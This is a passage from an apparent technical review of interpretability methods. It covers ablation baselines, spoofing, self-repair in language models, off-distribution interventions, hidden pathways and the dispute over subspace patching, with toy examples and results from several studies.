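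Li and Janson give the example of a classifier with two possible inputs, x and x′, which have different labels. The network relies entirely on one component to distinguish them, and normally gives the right label a probability of 1. If the network lost this information and responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of 0.5. Li and Janson measure loss by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, so the loss in this case would be log 2, or about 0.69. But if a researcher inserts the activation from x′ while the network processes x, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The network produces this activation naturally when it processes x′, so using activations from real inputs doesn't prevent spoofing.

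### The proof that the optimised constant does the least damage

Every total ablation removes all the information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any difference in damage between two of them to spoofing. They prove that no total ablation does less damage on average than the optimised constant. We write g(a) for the average loss when the constant a replaces the activation.

1. By definition, the optimised constant a* minimises g, so g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a.
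2. Any total ablation inserts some value R, fixed or random, that is independent of the input X.
3. Because of this independence, the runs in which R happens to equal a contain the usual mix of inputs, so their average loss is g(a).
4. The overall loss of the ablation is the average of g(R). None of the numbers in this average is below g(a*), so the average can't be either.

The loss gap is the ablated network's loss minus the intact network's. The intact network's loss is zero because the loss measures the difference from the intact network's own output, so the optimised constant also has the smallest gap. The proof does not cover matched-counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the input. It also holds only for the exact minimum, which gradient descent may not find.

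Li and Janson measured the gap for each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The second column of the table gives the rank correlation with matched-counterfactual ablation, which is 1 if both methods rank the components in the same order of importance.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Average gap |
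|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Matched | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |
| Optimised | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |

They argue that spoofing accounts for about 89% of the median component's gap under zero ablation, 67% under mean ablation and 82% under resampling. They use matched inputs for comparison because these should cause less spoofing. The comparison supports their method only partly, since a matched replacement can miss components that carry information other than the names.

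The matched and optimal gaps are close for the median component, but the average matched gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. A minority of components must account for most of that difference. For those components, the two methods give very different estimates of the damage caused by removal, even though the overall rankings are similar.

Optimised constants also make small circuits look better. Li and Janson searched for circuits with 1,000 connections and ablated everything outside them. The best circuit's loss with optimised constants was 32% lower than with matched inputs, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. With optimised constants, the best circuit of the same size as the one Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand had 29% less loss than theirs. With the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the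 hand-built one. Li and Janson think the hand-built circuit probably contains the important parts, and that the other methods raise its loss through spoofing by the parts outside it.

One experiment on factual recall replaced the subject of each prompt with an optimised constant instead of adding noise, then restored the normal outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. With noise, no five neighbouring layers recovered more than 20.2%. Restoring layers in the middle of the network recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore showed much more clearly which layers matter.

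### Is the smallest gap the right measure?

One objection is that researchers choose the constant to improve the network's performance. The constant can carry information about the task, including which answer is usually right, though not about the current input.

The two-label classifier shows how much this can matter. Suppose a fraction p of the inputs have the first label, and some constant can produce any probability between 0 and 1. The best constant makes the network give the first label a probability of p on every input, and the gap is

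−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The smallest gap is 0.69 when the labels are equally common, 0.33 when p is 0.9, 0.06 when p is 0.99, and zero when every input has the first label. The component alone determines the answer in each case, and only the mix of inputs changes. The smallest gap therefore measures how much the task depends on information from the component that varies between inputs. Li and Janson set out to measure this, but it is not the same as how much the component contributes to producing the answer.

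Mean ablation has a similar weakness, because the mean also shifts towards the activation that goes with the common answer. This is less of a problem in the indirect-object task, where the names vary and no single name is usually right. But a constant could still preserve what the prompts have in common, such as the next word being a name. Researchers could check for this by fitting the constant on one mix of answers and measuring the gap on another.

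The choice of loss also matters. Li and Janson's loss compares predictions with those of the intact network, so no constant can score better than the intact network. The interpretability benchmark *MIB* (2025) uses a version of the method that trains the constant to match the task's correct answers instead. Such a constant could score better than the intact network by making common answers more likely than the network normally does. *MIB* stops training when the loss on separate validation prompts no longer improves, which limits memorisation of particular prompts. The constant can still learn the typical answer, because that is the same in the training and validation prompts.

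Other researchers do the opposite and look for the ablation that does the most damage. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides a network's weights into small parts, and counts a part as fully unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same no matter how much of that part is removed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests such claims by multiplying each supposedly unimportant part by a number between 0 and 1. It draws some of these numbers at random and chooses others by gradient ascent to make the error as large as possible.

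The conventions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. In the two-value network, a constant of 1 leaves the output intact, so the optimal gap is zero. But multiplying the activation by a number between 0 and 1 can change the output from 1 to anything from 0 to 4. A small optimal gap shows that the network can perform well without the component's information if it receives a suitable constant. The stricter, worst-case test resembles the requirement that "off" have a determinate effect, and passing it would show that the choice of replacement hardly matters. The stricter test is better evidence that a component is irrelevant, but using it to estimate how much the component's information contributes would mostly measure spoofing.

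### A disturbance of the same size

Damage can also depend on how far a replacement moves the residual stream and on how sensitive the network is at that point. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares each ablation with a disturbance of equal size that is unrelated to what the component computed.

They studied MambaVision, a family of image classifiers whose later layers combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence. They measured accuracy on 50,000 images, each belonging to one of 1,000 classes. If h is a block's output and m is its mean over 256 reference images, mean ablation adds the perturbation

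d = m − h

to the residual stream. The size-matched null, their comparison condition, adds the same numbers in shuffled order. For example, (3, 0, −4) might become (−4, 3, 0), which has the same length but points in another direction. Kousar and Zia used ten random orders per block, and kept each order fixed for all images and positions. The content effect is

C = accuracy with the shuffled perturbation − accuracy with the real ablation

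If C is positive, the real ablation does more harm than a disturbance of the same size in the same place.

For comparison, they ran the same test on two image classifiers without Mamba blocks. DeiT-Small keeps the same resolution throughout, while Swin-T lowers it in stages, as MambaVision does. The table gives results for the smallest MambaVision model, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Average drop from ablating one block | Largest content effect, either sign | Blocks with a statistically significant effect | Content share |
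|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the real and shuffled perturbations did almost the same damage. The average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016, well within the margin of 0.10 that Kousar and Zia had set for treating the two as equivalent. The most harmful ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while shuffled perturbations at the same block lowered it by 1.29 on average. In an ordinary ablation study, that block would have ranked as the most important. Kousar and Zia attribute its rank to its position, because the network is several times more sensitive to disturbances at some points than at others.

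Kousar and Zia warn that the absolute effects are small partly because the damage is small. A block whose removal causes a drop of only 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. The last column of the table therefore divides the root mean square of the content effects by that of the drops, correcting for sampling noise. On this scale MambaVision-T is close to Swin-T, and the two larger MambaVision models have shares of 0.42 and 0.25. Kousar and Zia conclude that MambaVision is unusually robust to losing any one block, not that its blocks lack content effects.

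DeiT-Small's high share also needs careful interpretation, because it counts effects of either sign. In the second layer, the real ablation lowered performance by 9.7 points and the shuffled perturbation by 5.4, which is good evidence that the layer's content matters. But in the first layer, the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4 points, while the shuffled perturbation lowered it by 10.1. Leaving out the first layer reduces the share from 0.91 to about 0.46, so much of the original figure reflects how harmful shuffling is in that layer.

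A general difficulty with the shuffled null is that it adds a disturbance to the block's original output, so later blocks still receive most of the information in a distorted form, whereas real ablation removes it. The two could do equal damage for different reasons, although it would be a strange coincidence if this happened in block after block. Shuffling can also put large numbers into channels whose values are normally small. To check whether this mattered, Kousar and Zia ran a second null that keeps each number in its channel and randomly flips its sign, and got nearly the same average content effect in MambaVision-T. Neither null controls for the direction of the perturbation, so a positive C could mean that the network is especially sensitive to changes in the direction of the real ablation.

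The size of the change may also explain part of the difference between resampling and mean ablation. The average squared distance between two independent activations is twice the average squared distance between an activation and the mean, so a resampled replacement disturbs the stream about √2 times as much. In MambaVision-T, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none. Some of this extra damage, which Li and Janson would count as spoofing, may come from making a larger change at a sensitive point.

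When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Shuffled perturbations of the same six blocks lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, or 2.5 times the sum of their separate drops, even when they shared a shuffling order so that they could reinforce one another as the real perturbations do. The attention blocks clearly carry content that the network needs, but ablating them one at a time hardly reveals it.

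### Self-repair

Ablating GPT-2 small's Name Mover heads did little damage, partly because other heads took over the copying. McGrath and colleagues studied this self-repair in their 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They distinguish an ablation's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred next word. The direct effect is the change when every later component keeps its normal output. The total effect is the change when later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream, as they do in an ordinary ablation.

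In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though the ablation could also disrupt later components. After McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the preferred word. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that word's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, if an ablation there removed a direct contribution of 10, the measured drop would be about 3.

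Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might cause the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small. But the 7-billion-parameter model showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components and so favour robustness, but they did not test this.

In a simple model, two quite different arrangements can hide a component's contribution. One component writes x, which is normally 5, and a later component writes f, so the output is x + f.

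- In self-repair, f is 0 when x has its normal value and 5 otherwise. Setting x to 0 leaves the output at 5.
- In erasure, f is always −x. The output is 0 before and after the ablation.

In both cases the direct effect is a loss of 5 and the total effect is zero. But in the first case the later component starts working only after the ablation, whereas in the second it was already cancelling x beforehand.

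Partial erasure could produce figures like the one for the middle layers without any backup. Suppose a component writes 10 and a later one always writes −0.7 times as much, so the normal output is 3. Removing the first component lowers the output to 0, so the total effect is 3 instead of 10. The later component has only stopped subtracting 7, but this looks like restoring 70% of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this kind of opposition is already present in the intact model, and that earlier studies mostly looked for compensating components only after an ablation. It describes a replacement value as a dose, so zero and the dataset mean give different doses. In the example, replacing the 10 with a mean of 8 would lower the output by only 0.6.

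Both mechanisms can operate in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another, from the language model Pythia-410M. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying gradually almost stopped doing so. The study also removed the retrieval heads' contribution only from the direct input to selected later heads. The backup heads did not respond, so losing that direct input was not enough by itself to make them contribute more.

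### Ablating the backups as well

If one component compensates for the loss of another, removing both should do more damage than the sum of removing each alone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the indirect-object task in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Setting GPT-2 small's three Name Mover heads to zero lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Removing the Name Movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been limiting the damage.

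They prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can miss a backup completely. In a simplified version of their construction, a primary component q and a backup b are each 1 normally and 0 when ablated, and the output is

q + (1 − q) × b

When components q and b are both present, the output is 1. Removing b leaves it at 1, and so does removing q, because b takes over. Removing both gives 0. A third component that never affects the output would have the same activation as b, the same zero effect when ablated and the same zero gradient, meaning that small changes to either one wouldn't affect the output. No score based on these quantities could distinguish it from b, so a researcher has to remove q before testing them.

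Their method therefore ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the Name Movers, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. They compared this ranking with one based on ablating each head only in the intact model, using four kinds of replacement. The scores below are the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

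| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth after removing the Name Movers | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

"Resampled" here means one activation drawn at random for each head and used for every prompt. "Gaussian" means a random vector with the head's usual mean and spread, which replaces the activation instead of adding noise to it. The choice of replacement changed the intact-model score by up to 0.15 but the growth score by only 0.03. The order of the ablations mattered much more than the inserted value for finding the backups.

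The response also depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method found the backups no better than chance, with an average score of 0.40. It predicted repair less well elsewhere. Across twelve further tests, the growth score agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires knowing which primary components to remove, and for most behaviours no list like the one for the indirect-object task exists.

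Damage can understate a component's role even if nothing else in the network responds to the ablation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows this for networks whose components' contributions add up. Suppose a network has two components and answers "yes" if the sum of their contributions is positive and "no" if it is negative. Each component contributes 3 on input A and −1 on input B. Removing either component on B changes the sum from −2 to −1, so the answer is still "no" and the component seems unnecessary. But patching in either component's contribution from A gives 3 − 1 = 2, which changes the answer to "yes". The results differ because the activation patch measures the difference between a component's contributions on two inputs, while the ablation measures its contribution on one of them.

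In this example, losing each component changes the score, but the yes-or-no answer doesn't show the individual changes. A metric such as accuracy can therefore make joint ablations look disproportionately harmful even without self-repair, which may explain part of the sevenfold effect in MambaVision. The indirect-object result is harder to explain this way, because Gong and colleagues measured a logit difference. If the heads' contributions added up, removing them together would have done about as much damage as the separate ablations combined, not 1.9 times as much.

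Self-repair also complicates the case for optimised constants. If only some constants activate backup components, choosing the constant that does the least damage will tend to favour the ones that activate them. The gap would then be small because other components had taken over the ablated component's function, even if that component performed most of it in the intact network.

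## Activations the network never produces by itself

An intervention can put a network into an off-distribution state, meaning one with activations or combinations of activations that no natural input would produce. Zeroing an attention head often does this. Replacing the head's output with its output on another prompt can do it too, because the copied output may not fit the rest of the residual stream. Researchers usually intervene to learn how a network handles ordinary inputs, and its response to an off-distribution state may not be good evidence about that.

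Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, study how common such states are and when they mislead researchers. They call a departure from the natural activations a divergence. A divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the researcher's claim, and pernicious if it produces the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

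### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disk with centre c and radius r. Two of them lie on its edge, at c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r). A researcher copies the first coordinate from one point into the other, which gives c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = √2 × r ≈ 1.41r

Each coordinate still has a value that occurs naturally, but the new point is well outside the disk.

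Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between points in a set always gives a point in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be an axis-aligned box. For any other convex shape, some swap leads outside, but the proof does not show that a typical swap does. In a disk of radius r, for example, swapping coordinates between two points within r/√2 of the centre always gives a point inside the disk.

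To see what happens in practice, Grant and colleagues measured three methods on language models with 7 to 8 billion weights:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with its own reconstruction of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new coordinates for the activation and swaps some of them between two inputs. It trains the coordinates so that the swap changes the output as a proposed causal model predicts. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange accuracy.

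Grant and colleagues compared the edited activations with the natural ones that the edit should have reproduced. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this shows only that divergence is common, not that the methods or their findings are wrong.

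Some studies report that their interventions stayed close to natural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that activations of the language model Gemma 3 kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals after patching, steering and added noise, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But natural activations from different trials at the same position already had similarities of about 0.997 or more, so the measure can hardly detect a change in a few important directions. The study's control is more convincing evidence that general disruption is an unlikely explanation for the results. When applied at the next token position, the same interventions moved activations about as far but had a much smaller effect on the model's stated confidence.

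### A decision flipped by a silent unit

Grant and colleagues use a small network to show how divergence can mislead. It takes an activation with four coordinates, a₁ to a₄, and computes three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a₁ + 0.25a₂ + 0.5a₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, a₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)

The score is their sum, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average for class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class-B activation should change its class to A.

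| Activation | Coordinates | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
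| Average of class A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit flips both class-B activations to class A, so it is a complete success if judged only by its results. But in case 1, the whole score comes from u₃, which is zero on every natural activation. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour after an intervention. In case 2, the score comes from u₁, which also identifies one of the natural class-A activations. The edited activation is off-distribution in both cases, but only case 1 uses a hidden pathway.

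As a check, Grant and colleagues suggest moving each edited activation to the nearest point between the natural class-A activations. The score then drops to 0, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the flip. But the nearest point in both cases is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A, which the network doesn't assign to class A either. Every other point on the line between the two class-A activations has a positive score. The check therefore fails because of this single point, and it would reject case 2 as well as case 1.

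An average of natural activations therefore need not behave like any of them, as mean ablation of the two-value network also showed.

### Harmless divergence and dormant changes

Divergence clearly does no harm if the next step of the computation removes it. The null-space of a weight matrix W contains every vector v with Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to an activation h changes nothing after the multiplication, since

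W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

These spaces can be large. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the rest of the network.

Grant and colleagues extend the idea to all the computation after the intervention. A change is in the behavioural null-space if adding it to any activation in a given set leaves the final output the same. Suppose a network uses only the sign of a variable b, and b is naturally 1 when another variable a is low and 3 when a is high. Copying b = 1 into a run where a is high creates a pair of values that never occurs naturally, but the output doesn't change because b is still positive.

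Such a change can still matter for other claims. A later layer might respond to it and the layer after that might cancel the response. The final output would then be unaffected, but a claim about the layer that responded could be wrong. Grant and colleagues therefore don't think a universal list of harmless divergences is possible.

Divergence can also have no visible effect in one context and a large effect in another. To show this, they add a class C and a context value k to the small network. The three classes now have the scores

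A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + k − 1

and the highest score wins, with ties going to the earlier letter. After the edit in case 1, u₃ is 0.5 and the other units are 0, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores k − 0.5. The network answers A, as intended, as long as k is at most 0.75. Above that it answers C. On natural activations u₃ is 0, and the network never answers C unless k is above 1.25. A researcher who tests the edit only with low values of k would not discover that it produces wrong answers between 0.75 and 1.25.

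Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes. Ruling them out would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice, so they recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued about hidden pathways in connection with DAS. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that patching a single direction in activation space can create the variable that the researcher hopes to find. Their toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

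h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the activation for 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The difference between the two activations is (4, 0, 4), and its component along this direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is therefore (3, 2, 1), so the difference in the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit, although the third unit hasn't changed.

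Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The model uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the neurons of an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream. Each patch is meant to make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

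| What the patch replaces | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminates most of the effect. Patching the whole layer even helps the model slightly. The residual stream direction passes both checks, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as faithful to the model's computation.

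They admit that the MLP result has another possible explanation. The layer might contain two signals about name position that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. They find this unlikely, partly because they could find a similar direction to patch even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Their theory also predicts such directions in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task.

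Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a good explanation may include some of this variation. If a patch works partly because of this variation, that is a fact about the network's geometry.

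Their main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can also make a correct direction fail. In the toy network, the correct direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from 5 into 1 with only the effective part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is lost.

This calculation depends on a choice of scale. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and the effective part has a length of only about 0.45. Rescaling that part to length 1 brings the output back to 5, so the correct direction passes, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection. The misleading direction also passes, because the output depends on only one weighted sum of the units and every direction has the same effective part after rescaling. Without rescaling,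 the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one only 20%. Neither version of the test works in the toy network, so the case against the MLP direction depends on the evidence from GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that evidence. The MLP patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. They point out that a 50% fall in logit difference can be a tiny change in probability, such as from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a component can matter without changing the answer alone, since three components with this effect would change it together. Here, removing 46.7% of the logit difference would have a substantial effect, reducing the usual odds in favour of the right name from about 35 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1, though the model would still usually choose that name.

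The reply is stronger on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues note that a direction trained and tested on one pair may fit only that pair. It is not surprising that the experiment found some direction that can change the answer.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

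Even the residual-stream direction, which both sides accept as a real finding, removes 140.7% of the logit difference, while replacing the whole activation removes only 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

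An example from Grant and colleagues makes this easy to check. A network's output is

h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the first two terms cancel. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching everything from the second into the first changes the output by −2. Patching only h₂ also changes it by −2, even though h₂ never affects the answer in a natural run. Patching h₂, h₃ and h₄ together changes it by −4, twice the effect of the whole, because the patch leaves out h₁, which would have contributed +2.

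DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models, at the last state before the output. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction learned on movie reviews had about three times the effect of the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, so that training aimed to match the whole state's effect.

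The excess can be larger inside the network. At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of the same model, patching the whole state had about 10% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while patching only along the learned direction had 86%. Keeping all later attention weights at their original values removed 89% of the learned direction's effect, so the direction worked mostly by changing where later heads attend.

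Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole state alongside that of any learned direction. In GPT-2's MLP layer, this would mean reporting −8% for the whole state and 46.7% for the learned direction. The comparison shows how much of the effect the network produces when the entire natural activation is inserted, but they acknowledge that it does not settle whether to call the rest an illusion.

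### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful interventions use a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to two models with about 7 billion weights. Each planted unit switches on only if the input to its layer goes further in a chosen direction than it does on any benchmark prompt. The units therefore stay off on all of these prompts and don't affect the model's normal answers. After a successful intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the units off and see whether the answer changed back.

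Measuring how far an edited activation is from natural ones can fail to detect a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen scored several such measures by the probability that an intervention that relied on a planted pathway ranked as more unusual than one that did not, where chance is 0.5. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation scored only 0.21 to 0.46. Successful interventions that relied on the planted pathway therefore tended to be closer to natural activations than those that used the normal route. Liu and Chen think this is because a small edit can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a large one.

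This is a problem for tools that rely on distance. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average, relative to the natural spread in each direction. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched activation if this distance is above 2, and labels it pernicious if the patch also has a sizeable effect. In Liu and Chen's tests, Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, the task and the type of pathway. The labelling rule is also too strict, because an off-distribution edit can work through units that natural inputs use, as case 2 of the small network shows.

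Liu and Chen got better results with a method that checks what happens after the edit. It reruns the model while forcing every later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer shrinks, the intervention relied on unusual activity. The method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. On the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Such combinations are hard to detect because, like the point outside the disk in the circle proof, they have a natural value in every coordinate.

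When the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. The percentages were lower for subject–verb agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how a network normally works if an easier hidden pathway is available.

It is less clear how often unmodified models contain such routes. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was a version of DAS that they barred from using the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of this version's successes on subject–verb agreement showed signs of a hidden pathway. These results are encouraging for standard methods, but the check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of activations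 was unnatural, so it would miss nearly all cases of that kind in unmodified models.

### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

One repair is to add a penalty for divergence when training an intervention. Grant and colleagues use the counterfactual latent loss, which pulls the edited activation ĥ towards a target t. The target is an average of natural activations that already have the values the edit should produce. The loss is

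½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½cos(ĥ, t)

so it falls as the two vectors get closer and point in more similar directions. They multiply it by an adjustable weight and add it to the usual DAS loss. In a language model with 7 billion weights, small values of the weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy.

They also tried a version of the loss that applies only to the coordinates DAS identified as causal. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this loss alone reduced the distance along those coordinates from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned coordinates also worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for about 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

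The loss penalises all divergence, including the harmless kind, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence does not rule out active hidden pathways. The target is also a weakness because it is an average of natural activations, and in their small network the average of class A does not count as class A.

Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the later MLP layers. For DAS on GPT-2's pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on a planted out-of-range pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked much less well when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal. DAS succeeded less often, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathway. They tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

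Other researchers try to learn the shape that natural activations form and keep altered activations on it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers lie in order around a loop. Moving an activation in a straight line from one day to another cuts across the loop, and the model's probability jumps between days that are not adjacent. Sometimes an unrelated word becomes more likely than any day. Moving the activation along a curve fitted through the averages shifts the probability smoothly from each day to the next.

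Wurgaft and colleagues got similar results for months, letters and ages, whose known order helps in fitting the curve. For activations without such simple structure, *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, on a language model's activations. Researchers can then use the diffusion model to keep edits close to what the network naturally produces. Both methods control the activation at the point of the edit, but Liu and Chen found that an activation can look natural there without the network using its natural mechanism.

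### When an unnatural state is a fair test

Researchers can answer some questions only by putting the network in an unnatural state. If two variables always rise and fall together on natural inputs, a researcher can't tell from natural activations which of them the network uses. The researcher has to change one and hold the other fixed, which produces an off-distribution combination. Forbidding such combinations would rule out many of the comparisons that make interventions more informative than observation. Grant and colleagues give a similar example, in which a researcher moves an activation within the supposed null-space to check that nothing happens.

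The researcher may also want to know what the network can do, not just what it normally does. Liu and Chen accept that off-distribution computation may be fine for a claim that some direction is sufficient to control a behaviour. Makelov and colleagues take the same view of editing facts in a model. An edit is supposed to change the network, so it is acceptable for it to use a dormant pathway. But a successful edit does not show that the network had stored the original fact in the edited layer.

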